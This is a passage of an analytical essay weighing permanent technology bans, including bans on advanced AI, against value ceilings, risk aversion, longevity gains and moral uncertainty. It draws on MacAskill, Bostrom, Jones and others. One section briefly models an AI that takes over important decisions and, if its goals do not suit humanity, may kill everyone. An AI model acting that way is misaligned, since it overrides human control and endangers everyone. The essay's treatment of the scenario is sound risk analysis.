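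Value could level off if exact duplicates add nothing. Perhaps two brains in identical states share a single experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues on ethical and epistemological grounds that there would be two experiences. The ethical appeal is clear, since if there were only one, running a second copy of a mind in agony would do no further harm.

Discounting only exact duplicates wouldn't produce a low ceiling on value. MacAskill notes in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that changing the colour of a background object would be enough to make an experience new, so it would count almost in full. The best future would then contain a huge number of lives that differed only in trivial details.

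The saturation view also discounts near-duplicates. It treats possible kinds of experience as points in a space, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value at its own point and at those close to it, and better experiences add more. As value builds up at a point, further experiences add less there, and the value at that point cannot exceed a limit. The value of the world is the total across all points, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

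In MacAskill's toy version, the landscape is a three-by-three grid and no cell can be brighter than 1. Most kinds of experience light up their own cell and the adjacent ones. A world with only one kind of experience can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 even if it contains trillions of people. A world with varied experiences can reach a value close to 9.

MacAskill supports the view partly by arguing that most people, given an extremely long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses a related worry about "interestingness": even if technology kept our descendants from ever feeling bored, they could still run out of objectively interesting things to do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety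 makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill accepts this, but replies that the same is true of any view on which art or nature has value of its own.

Variety is the most convincing explanation of why value would level off, but it's unclear how much it helps a restrained civilization. MacAskill thinks that getting close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Even if all 5 × 10^18 people in common-sense utopia were different, they would account for only about five in every million of 10^24 forms. Their share would be larger if the theory counted experiences instead of lives, as MacAskill prefers, because one life contains many experiences. But he also says that a future full of joyful and highly diverse human-like lives could achieve only a small fraction of possible value if it left out alien and artificial forms of life.

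In the version MacAskill favours, two identical blissful lives are worth almost twice as much as one, and diminishing returns matter only when there are enormous numbers of near-duplicates. A civilization around one star could still have many worthwhile things to add.

### The St. Petersburg paradox

A different argument for a ceiling comes from decision theory. In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one unit to the expected value: half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8. There are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite, and the gamble is better than any prize it could pay.

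Anyone who plays the first of two independent St. Petersburg gambles will be disappointed with the result, whatever it is, and will want to exchange it for a ticket to the second. Yet the two tickets were equally good to begin with. The paradox goes away if value has a ceiling. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 units, for instance, the gamble is worth only about 11 units.

MacAskill has also pointed out that the most natural extension of the axioms of expected utility theory to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires a bounded scale. This is awkward for defenders of the linear view who rely on Harsanyi's theorem, which uses the ordinary version of those axioms.

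But the argument barely constrains how high the ceiling is. A ceiling a million times higher than the value of the full future would solve the paradox and leave the break-even probability for a ban almost unchanged. Concluding that a ban keeps most of the value also requires the intuitions about common-sense utopia, or some other reason to think the ceiling is low.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

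Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid both extreme gambles and extreme caution. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1 percent. Every trade looks excellent, but after accepting 50,000 of them, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than a one in 10^21 chance of giving 10^50,000 years.

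Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three defects:

- Reckless theories recommend giving up any guaranteed good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of some much larger finite one.
- Timid theories sometimes permit turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny reduction in the probability of success.
- Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

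If we compare gambles by expected value, a theory is timid exactly when it puts an upper limit on value. Anyone who accepts such a limit therefore has to turn down one of the devil's trades. The saturation view at least gives a reason to do so. At some point, the only way to create ten times as much happiness is to add near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance, and Forethought argues that this isn't worth even a small risk.

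Timid theories have further problems. Consider a machine with a 10 percent chance of being switched on, which would then save 1,000 lives. Suppose a change to the machine means that, if switched on, it will save 10,000 people 99 percent of the time and 999 otherwise. This is obviously an improvement. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After a thousand such changes, there is a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and a 90.1 percent chance of saving no one. A theory that is timid about saving lives can imply that this is no better than the original 10 percent chance of saving 1,000. It then has to reject at least one of the changes, even though each makes the larger number ten times as big and lowers the unlikely smaller number by only one.

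Timidity can also make small harms outweigh enormous benefits. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is extremely close to the ceiling on value. One gamble gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The bounded view favours the first gamble, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years.

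Bounded views can still favor policies that are very unlikely to help anyone. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful too. A conspiracy theory holds that earlier generations falsified the records to hide a terrible history. If the historians are right, the world is already near the ceiling, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. A bounded view may therefore rank that benefit below a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. This happens because bounded views violate separability, making the value of helping people today depend on how good the past was. The linear view avoids this problem.

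Reckless theories have serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas construct a version of the St. Petersburg gamble for every such theory, without assuming expected utility theory. Given some very weak further assumptions, these theories also imply that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite reward for certain.

Some philosophers try to keep value unbounded and avoid recklessness by ignoring very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas reply that any cutoff creates strange results near it, since a tiny chance just above the cutoff can justify giving up any finite good, while one just below it counts for almost nothing. Ignoring small probabilities also does little to support a ban. Someone who held the linear view and ignored probabilities below one in 100,000 would still choose unrestricted development if the chance of surviving it were one in 1,000.

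Ordinary risk aversion doesn't help much more. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, cautious people give a good result less weight than its probability. Suppose they square the probability, so that a 10 percent chance counts as 1 percent. If value is linear and s is 10^-22, they should still choose development if the chance of surviving it is above one in 100 billion.

A more radical response is to stop using the theory in such cases. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reaction to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory fails when values are huge and that people can sometimes violate it without being irrational. On this view, someone can refuse the gambles without believing in a ceiling on value. But the break-even formula no longer applies, so a civilization considering a ban would need another way to decide how much risk is too much.

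### How far to trust the intuitions

Defenders of the linear view can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers like 10^22. Beckstead and Thomas see some hope of explaining away the implausibility of recklessness in this way. People struggle to comprehend such large payoffs. They may also bring in doubts that would be sensible in real life, such as whether the evidence is sound or someone is tricking them, even when the example rules these out.

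This is a good reply to the one in 10^22 gamble. It is less convincing against MacAskill's 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times the size, since most people understand both numbers well enough. But they may still picture two trillion happy people much as they picture a hundred billion, so even this reaction could be partly a failure of imagination.

Suppose 20 common-sense utopias already exist around 20 different stars, and there is a 10 percent chance that some danger will destroy them all. The only way to remove the danger is to destroy 19 of them. Doing so would be monstrous, but it would produce the better expected outcome if one utopia had 95 percent of the value of 20.

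Someone who thinks value has a ceiling can say that killing people is much worse than never creating them, and most of us would agree. But that gives existing people special importance, which is different from saying that total value levels off as the population grows. It could explain why people refuse to gamble with common-sense utopia even if value has no ceiling.

MacAskill raises the gambles as an objection to the linear view, but he has said that views on which value diminishes are "really problematic" too, and that he has no positive view he is excited about.

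## How much existing people stand to gain from more resources

Someone who refuses to gamble with a happy society may care mainly about the people already in it. On a "person-affecting" view, only benefits and harms to particular people matter, and in the simplest version, only people alive now count. On that version, a future with 10^22 settled stars is better than a future with one only if today's eight billion people benefit from the other stars.

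Most of what people want is resource-satiable, meaning that a limited quantity of resources meets the want almost completely. A first house matters a great deal, a second matters much less, and a thousandth would be mostly a burden. People whose wants are all like this could give away the distant galaxies to someone who values them more and lose almost nothing. But a permanent technology ban could also deprive them of years of life, and it is much less clear that the desire for more years is satiable.

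### How quickly money loses its value

Economists usually describe the value of consumption to a person with this curve:

**u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)**

Here c is what the person consumes in a year, ū is a constant, and γ (gamma) is the curvature, which sets how quickly extra money loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ = 1 and a quarter as much if γ = 2. (At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use ū + ln c instead.) As consumption grows, utility rises without limit if γ is 1 or less, but approaches ū and never reaches it if γ is greater than 1.

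The constant ū matters because the alternative is death, which has a utility of zero. Its value depends on how good life is now. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from estimates that preventing the death of a 40-year-old American is worth about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years they have left to live, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes. If present consumption is set to 1, present utility is 6, so ū is 6 at γ = 1 and 7 at γ = 2.

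Suppose a ban would keep living standards where they are, while the banned technologies would make everyone a thousand times richer. At γ = 1, utility would rise from 6 to 6 + ln 1000, or 12.9. The restrained future would have a value share of 6/12.9 = 0.46, and the break-even risk of catastrophe would be 54 percent. At γ = 2, utility would rise from 6 to only 7 − 1/1000 = 6.999. The value share would be 0.86 and the break-even risk 14 percent.

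| γ | Break-even risk if people get 10 times richer | 1,000 times richer | Infinitely rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 54% | any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

At γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption already provides nine tenths of all the good that money could ever do.

A civilization with one star could raise its consumption far more than tenfold. By Ord's figures, the Sun gives off about 3 × 10^13 times as much power as humanity now uses. If consumption grew in proportion, then at γ = 2 it would be worth taking a risk of only about one in 200 trillion to gain all the other stars. At γ = 1, the formula gives a utility of 37 with one star and 83 with everything in reach, so the break-even risk would be 55 percent. But people alive today could never collect most of that wealth. Someone who stayed near Earth for the next 1,400 years could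 receive nothing from more than 700 light years away, because a probe has to travel out and its cargo has to travel back. Being unable to leave the solar system is therefore a small loss for existing people. Losing the technologies themselves could hurt them more, if those technologies would have made them much richer or healthier at home.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones built two models of this choice for artificial intelligence. In the first, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is about as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. The 10 percent gain is larger, so, in this model, people should use the AI.

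As they get richer, though, their lives become more valuable compared with money. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from another year's risk then equals the gain from another year's growth. At γ = 1 they reach that point after 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a one in three chance of extinction along the way. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. At γ = 3 they should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

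If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the first year costs 12 percent of consumption and brings only 10 percent, so people should never start, for any of these values of γ. Jones says that both risk figures are made up, and nobody can yet tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent one.

The second model is closer to the choice about a permanent ban. The risk comes all at once, when people adopt the technology, so the highest acceptable risk is again p\* = 1 − s. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. The highest acceptable risk is 35 percent when γ is just above 1, but 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3.

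Jones also considers the most extreme benefit possible, where AI immediately makes consumption infinite. With γ at 1 or below, this would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. At γ = 2, it justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. That is half the 14 percent in the table above, because people in this model get steadily richer without AI too and would come close to the ceiling anyway.

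Jones's planner counts people born later as well as people alive now, but births affect these formulas only by lowering the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Someone who counts only existing people and discounts their future by 1 percent a year gets the same answers.

Poorer people should be more willing to take the risk. At γ = 2, an average American should accept up to a 14 percent risk of death in exchange for infinite wealth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 29 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 7 percent. A ban that suits people in rich countries may therefore seem much worse to people in poor ones.

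### How poor someone would have to be to prefer death

The same reasoning shows a weakness in these numbers. At γ = 2, Jones's assumptions imply that a life on about $5,700 a year, one seventh of average American consumption, is worth nothing. At γ = 3, the figure is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and few of them would say they'd be better off dead.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on this zero point. At γ = 2, if life becomes worthless at 1/k of present consumption, infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 1/k. Jones's assumptions make k equal to 7, so the limit is about 14 percent. If an average American's life would still be worth living at anything above $400 a year, k is 100 and the limit falls to 1 percent.

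The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they first released in 2025, get very low figures this way. They imagine an AI that can do every valuable task better than people and takes over the important decisions. If its goals suit humanity, the economy grows by as much as 40 percent a year. If they don't, everyone may die. Without such an AI, growth stays at 1.75 percent. With growth of 30 percent under AI and a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is:

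- any risk short of certainty at γ = 0.7
- 45 percent at γ = 1
- 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5
- about one in 87,000 at γ = 2

Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum a person needs to survive. That is a reasonable choice, but their results fit present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. If the minimum is instead a hundredth of present consumption, the same formulas give about 6 percent at γ = 1.5 and 0.5 percent at γ = 2. Both figures are low enough to support caution at these curvatures, but they are far less extreme than the original ones.

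They also calculate the earliest certain extinction that people would accept in return for rapid growth until then. With the same growth and discount rates, it is 42 years away at γ = 1 and 196 years away at γ = 1.5. Nobody alive today would live to see the second date without a great advance in medicine.

### Does ordinary curvature apply to extinction?

Economists mostly estimate γ from choices unrelated to extinction, such as how people save or what financial risks they take. Growiec and Prettner warn that it isn't obvious we can infer how cautious people would be about extinction from their willingness to spread consumption over time. They say the question is unexplored apart from a few earlier papers that used the same curve.

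One reason for doubt is that most people don't treat extinction as many separate deaths. Jones's planner is indifferent between losing a tenth of the population for certain and a one in ten chance of losing everyone, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of death either way. Many people think the second is far worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this view has an evolutionary origin, since a population can replace individuals who die but can't recover from losing everyone. If only the prospects of existing people count, the planner's indifference is hard to fault. People who reject it must care about something else, such as humanity's survival.

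Curvature also varies with the kind of choice. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues asked people to make hypothetical choices about risk, consuming now or later, and giving to others, and corrected the results for errors in survey responses. They also used a new measure of how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. Median curvature ranged from 0.6 to 13.2. It was highest for altruism, followed by risk, inequality, and choices between present and future.

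That range is wide enough to support almost every position on a ban. With Jones's starting utility of 6, becoming a thousand times richer justifies an 86 percent risk of death at γ = 0.6 and a 1.3 percent risk at γ = 13.2. Each person's γ also seems to vary with the type of choice. Answers to different questions about the same type of choice had correlations above 0.8, but the correlation between a person's aversion to risk and to inequality was only about 0.3.

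Since a decision about a ban is a gamble, aversion to risk is the most relevant of these, and it is among the higher ones, which favors caution. But the survey answers came from imagined choices, and they don't establish whether people who are careful with their income would be equally careful, or less so, when they could gain more wealth than they have ever known. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to take risks.

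### Longer lives

All this changes if the banned technologies would also have made people live longer. Jones's second model assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. In another version, AI halves the death rate and life expectancy rises to 200:

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
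|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, the maximum acceptable risk is almost six times as high when AI doubles lifespans as when it only brings growth. Going from rapid growth to infinite consumption raises it far less.

Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people can expect to live. Comparing them therefore doesn't depend on how quickly extra money loses its value. With a discount rate of 1 percent, halving the death rate raises a person's expected future from 50 discounted years to 67. Someone who gained no money would accept a 25 percent risk of immediate death in exchange for that lower death rate. The richer the person is, the more these extra years matter compared with further wealth.

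Bostrom considers a much larger gain, from curing aging. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligent AI could cure aging, people might face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries for as long as they lived, and would then have about 1,400 years left on average. If p is the chance that developing the AI kills everyone, developing it would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so the break-even risk is about 97 percent. If the years after a cure were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be about 98.6 percent.

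If medical advances from AI added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would fall to one third. It would be higher for people with less time left, at 80 percent for someone with 5 years to live compared with 21 percent for a child with 75.

### Whether people get their fill of life

The 97 percent figure treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40 years. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person because they have already bought the things they most wanted. An extra year is different because enjoying friendships and pleasures one year doesn't use them up for the next. If health and surroundings stay good, the 300th year might be as good as the 30th.

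Yet Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, which suggests that returns diminish somewhat. Health economists' estimates of how people value length of life put the curvature between 0.15 and 0.35, which is enough to explain the refusal. With a curvature of 0.26, doubling someone's remaining years makes their future only 1.67 times as good, so they should want at least a 60 percent chance of success. But this curvature hardly affects the larger gamble, where the break-even risk falls from 97 to 93 percent.

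Any curvature below 1 also means the gains have no upper limit. Still, nobody has had to choose between one century and fourteen, and the curve might bend more sharply beyond the range anyone has measured.

Discounting matters more. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, most of those 1,400 years count for almost nothing, and the break-even risk drops to 44 percent even with no curvature.

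One could also hold that extra years add little to a life after about age 70. Someone who dies at 20 has missed a great deal, but someone who lives to 700 is not much better off than someone who lives to 70. On this view, curing aging would add little for the average person, who can already expect to live to about 70. A better quality of life could still justify some risk. If the next 40 years would be twice as good with the technology, the break-even risk would be 50 percent.

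Bostrom suspects that people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which successful medicine would largely prevent. Even now, old people often want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds were unwilling to give up more than one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life doesn't stop being valuable at 70, but we can infer little from it about life at 700.

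How much existing people would lose from a ban therefore depends on the technologies it covers. They would lose almost nothing from a ban on self-replicating space probes. They could lose nearly all the gains Bostrom describes from a ban on advanced AI, but only if medicine couldn't produce those gains without it. If people under the ban could still live 700 years, half as long as with AI, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 50 percent. If they could live 1,300 years, it would fall to about 7 percent.

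### How long existing people should wait

For existing people, a two-century pause would be about as bad as a permanent ban, since they would all die before it ended unless their lives were extended. Bostrom mainly asks how long they should wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk.

Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Without discounting, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent. Discounting by 3 percent a year lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Without discounting, permanent refusal is best only if the risk is extreme, such as 99 percent, and research does nothing to reduce it. With 3 percent discounting and no safety progress, permanent refusal is best even at a risk of 50 percent.

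Bostrom thinks researchers would learn fastest once they had a working system to study. In many of the models, the best course is therefore to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for a few months or years before putting it to full use. He doesn't treat this as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly designed pause could increase the danger or become permanent.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Even readers who don't share his reaction may doubt that existing people want only extra life-years. Many also want their grandchildren to flourish, or humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom acknowledges these preferences but leaves them out of the calculation.

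Concern for humanity's survival substantially lowers the break-even risk only if it is strong. If someone cares as much about humanity surviving as about 40 more years of their own life, the ban is worth 80 years to them and success is worth 1,440, so the break-even risk is still 94 percent. It falls to 49 percent if they care about humanity's survival as much as about 1,400 years of life.

### States and status

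Governments may decide about a ban, and they don't necessarily value resources as their citizens do. In *Part III*, the last of their reports on AI chips that could help countries verify each other's promises, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI. Each could cheat and try to win a decisive advantage. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, how much is winning worth?

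To a state that valued territory and resources linearly, having everything would be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as the share it would have had anyway, depending on the size of that share. The multiple would be at most 2 for a state with half of everything and 10 for a state with a tenth, whether the total was the Earth or every reachable galaxy. For a state that cared little for anything beyond its present holdings and rank, the multiple would be about 1. Aarne and Petrie settle on at most 1.5, which is a judgment about what seems reasonable, not a measurement.

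If winning is worth 1.5, a state that was certain to win would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to one third. Real rivals can also lose, which Aarne and Petrie count as no better than catastrophe. If an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, a state that values winning at 1.5 should cheat only if its chance of winning, assuming no disaster, is at least 74 percent. That threshold falls to 56 percent if winning is worth 2, and to 11 percent if it is worth 10. The agreement could easily fail if one side valued resources more than the other side thought. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed, so these figures understate the temptation to cheat.

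Some wants never satiate, such as a state's concern for its rank. Individuals have such wants too, like owning the largest house in town or the best art collection in the world. However much someone has, they are still in second place if a rival has more. If two people own one star each and care only about who has more, both will want another star, but giving each of them a billion stars would make neither better off.

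Competition for status can therefore make people fight over galaxies they have no other use for, even though more resources would not increase the total amount of status. A ban that limited everyone equally would not lower anyone's rank, but each person would have a reason to break it, because the first to do so would gain status over everyone else.

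## When some values are satiable and others are not

Many people can't decide whether value keeps growing with resources or levels off. They see no reason why a second happy star system should count for less than the first, but they also can't believe that a wonderful society is worth risking for a tiny chance at the rest of the universe. Other people have no such doubts but want two kinds of thing, such as a good life near home and as much happiness in the universe as possible. Most societies also contain some people with resource-satiable values and others with linear values.

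When some values are satiable and others are not, we need a way to combine two very different answers about permanent bans. If value rises linearly with resources, a permanent ban is worse than almost any risk of catastrophe, but if value has a low ceiling, a 20 percent risk might be enough to justify a ban.

### Averaging three theories

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of someone who divides their confidence equally between three kinds of utilitarianism. In the first, value has no upper or lower limit. In the second, it has both. In the third, it has the same upper limit as in the second but no lower limit, so a bad future can always get worse.

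| Theory | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53. If a ban would preserve that utopia, the break-even risk is 47 percent. The figures are illustrative, but replacing 0.0001 with 10^-22 would barely change the result, because the linear theory already contributes almost nothing to the average. The result depends mainly on how confident the person is that value has a ceiling. At 90 percent confidence, the average value is 0.72 and the break-even risk is 28 percent, while at 10 percent confidence they are 0.08 and 92 percent.

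The average behind these seemingly sensible compromises arbitrarily assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three theories. Each row of the table correctly shows how one theory ranks gambles, but just as one degree Celsius is not the same size as one degree Fahrenheit, a step from 0 to 1 in one row need not be the same size as in another.

A person who just has two kinds of desire can find the right exchange rate between them by asking which gambles they would take. Someone who is unsure which theory is true can't do this, because their reactions to gambles are part of the evidence they are unsure about.

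### Choosing an exchange rate

A normalization is a rule for setting these exchange rates. One rule assumes that the gap between the worst and best feasible futures is equally large on every theory. In the table, that gap is 10,001 units on the ceiling-only theory and 2 units on each of the others, so a unit on the ceiling-only theory counts about 1/5,000 as much as a unit on the others. The value share is then roughly the average of 0.0001 and 0.8, which is 0.40.

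Another rule is to assign a probability to every possible outcome and then rescale the theories so that their values all have the same variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. The main argument for this is that no theory then has higher stakes than another in general. The result depends on the probabilities. If the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, the value share is 0.38. If the best future has a probability of 1 percent, the worst 0.1 percent, and the other two share the rest equally, it drops to 0.16. On the linear theory, only the extreme outcomes differ much from one another, so when they are rare, its values have to be scaled up a lot to reach the same variance.

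Forethought also suggests comparing the theories two at a time. The unlimited theory and the ceiling-only theory treat suffering the same way, since twice as much is twice as bad on both. The worst future should therefore be equally bad on both, so 10,000 units on the ceiling-only theory equal one unit on the unlimited theory. The two theories with ceilings treat good futures the same way, so their best futures should be equally good. Together, these comparisons make the best future worth 1 on the unlimited theory and 0.0001 on each of the others. The value share falls to about 0.0003.

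| What is equal across the theories | Value share | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | 47% |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.40 | 60% |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 60% |
| Variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.38 | 62% |
| Variance, extreme outcomes rare | 0.16 | 84% |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

Changing the exchange rate could therefore move someone from rejecting a ban at a 50 percent risk of catastrophe to supporting it, or the reverse, even if their confidence in each theory stayed the same.

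Forethought shows a similar reversal with two other gambles. The cautious one offers a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The bold one offers a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. The cautious gamble is far better if the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same for every theory. It is only slightly better if theories are normalized by variance, and the bold gamble is much better under pairwise comparison.

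### How much the linear theory should count

Forethought tentatively thinks the unbounded theory should usually count for more. On the two methods it finds most plausible, variance and pairwise comparison, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded theory than on either bounded one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers five methods and finds none on which the best outcomes would be better if value had a reasonably low ceiling than if it had none.

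It objects to the other methods because they make a theory's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose someone at the time had set the value of the best future at 1 on every theory. On the linear theory, saving a city would now be worth less than a billionth as much as before, because the best future had grown so much, while on the bounded theories it would be worth about the same. The linear theory would lose nearly all its influence over ordinary decisions because the universe had turned out to be bigger, which Forethought calls absurd.

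This is a good objection, and it has an odd counterpart in decisions about bans. If the gap in value between extinction and the best outcome is held equal, the value share would be about 0.53 whether the affectable universe contained a million stars or 10^22. Someone could therefore learn that a ban gives up a billion times more resources than they had thought and have no reason to change their mind.

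But methods that avoid this problem can make the decision depend almost entirely on the linear theory. If the table used realistic figures for 10^22 stars, pairwise comparison would put the value share at about 3 × 10^-22. Even someone who gave the linear theory a one in a million chance of being true would have a value share below 10^-16, and should therefore accept near-certain extinction to avoid a ban. People who believe in a ceiling because they can't accept such gambles would still have to accept them.

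Forethought raises a related worry about theories on which the best uses of resources are extraordinarily good. Suppose the best uses are a thousand times as valuable as ordinary uses on one theory, a hundred thousand times on another, and ten billion times on a third. It seems unreasonable to be a hundred times less confident in each theory than in the one before. But if confidence falls more slowly than the value rises, the most extreme theory always contributes the most to expected value, which then has no finite limit.

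Nobody has found a neutral exchange rate between satiable and insatiable values. The universe-size objection makes equal gaps hard to defend in general, and anyone who thinks it wrong to gamble away common-sense utopia has an equally strong reason to distrust pairwise comparison.

One can avoid exchange rates by acting on whichever theory seems most likely. As the 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* points out, someone following this rule with 51 percent confidence in values that favor the distant universe would give those values everything. In a decision about a ban, a shift from 49 to 51 percent confidence in the linear theory would raise the break-even risk from 20 percent to almost 100 percent.

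### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a less abrupt method, in which a person imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. A delegate who cares strongly about one issue can give way on others to win support for it.

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2014 that delegates would also trade votes between possible universes, and that this would greatly weaken the linear theory in ours. People once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation. The best guess now is that it can support only a finite amount, on the order of 10^120 operations, before life and deliberate computation become impossible.

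Dai imagines two people who don't yet know this. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think there is a 50 percent chance that the universe can support only 10^120 operations and a 50 percent chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

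Eve expects to gain $450,000 on average, and Tom expects to lose the same amount. Tom is still happy with the deal because he can do so much more good with money in the large universe that he would pay almost any price to have more of it there.

Delegates in a moral parliament would make the same kind of deal. Before anyone knew the size of the universe, the linear delegates would have traded their votes in small universes for extra votes in large ones. We seem to live in a small one, so the delegates who care little about unused galaxies should be in charge here, even if the linear theory is quite likely to be true. With the figures in Forethought's table, removing the linear theory would raise the value share from 0.53 to 0.8 and lower the break-even risk from 47 to 20 percent.

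Dai presented this as a puzzle and admitted to still caring about the unused galaxies. An obvious reply is that no such deal was ever made. Treating it as binding requires following something like updateless decision theory, under which one acts on the policy that would have looked best before learning one's situation. Dai accepted that this theory might be wrong and that nobody knew how to apply its mathematics to humans. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai also acknowledged that a total utilitarian might not accept the argument.

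The parliament could also fail because of how it handles time. If it meets afresh for every decision, its delegates can't trade a vote now for a vote later, and they may make a series of choices that is worse than some alternative under every theory. If it settles everything in advance, it has to allow for all the ways people might change their minds about ethics. Dai thought any method would face this problem. A person whose theories can't trade will sometimes choose an option that isn't best under any of them, while allowing trades leads to the strange conclusion about small universes.

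Some of the deals might also be impossible to keep. In the large universe, the part of a person that wants a comfortable life would have to give up a lot for the far future. If people can't make such sacrifices for years without becoming less productive, that part of them has nothing to offer in such a deal. People also may not need hypothetical deals at all. A donor who splits money equally between present needs and the far future could give more to the far future after learning that the universe is huge, and less after learning that it is small.

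The most serious difficulty is that "small" depends on what the delegates expected. Suppose they had met in 1900 and bargained over whether the reachable universe contained one galaxy or 20 billion. The linear delegates would have traded for votes in the universe with 20 billion galaxies, which is the one we live in, so they would have far more influence over a ban than their numbers justified. Dai's conclusion requires the parliament to have met when people took unlimited computation seriously, and it's hard to see why that moment should have special authority.

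Dai's argument also applies to Forethought's view that the unbounded theory should count for more. In a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought accepts that if theories bargained without knowing what the world was like, unbounded ones would want most of their influence in worlds where people could create more value than they can here, perhaps an infinite amount. Unbounded theories should then have very little influence over what we do.

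### Dividing up the cosmos

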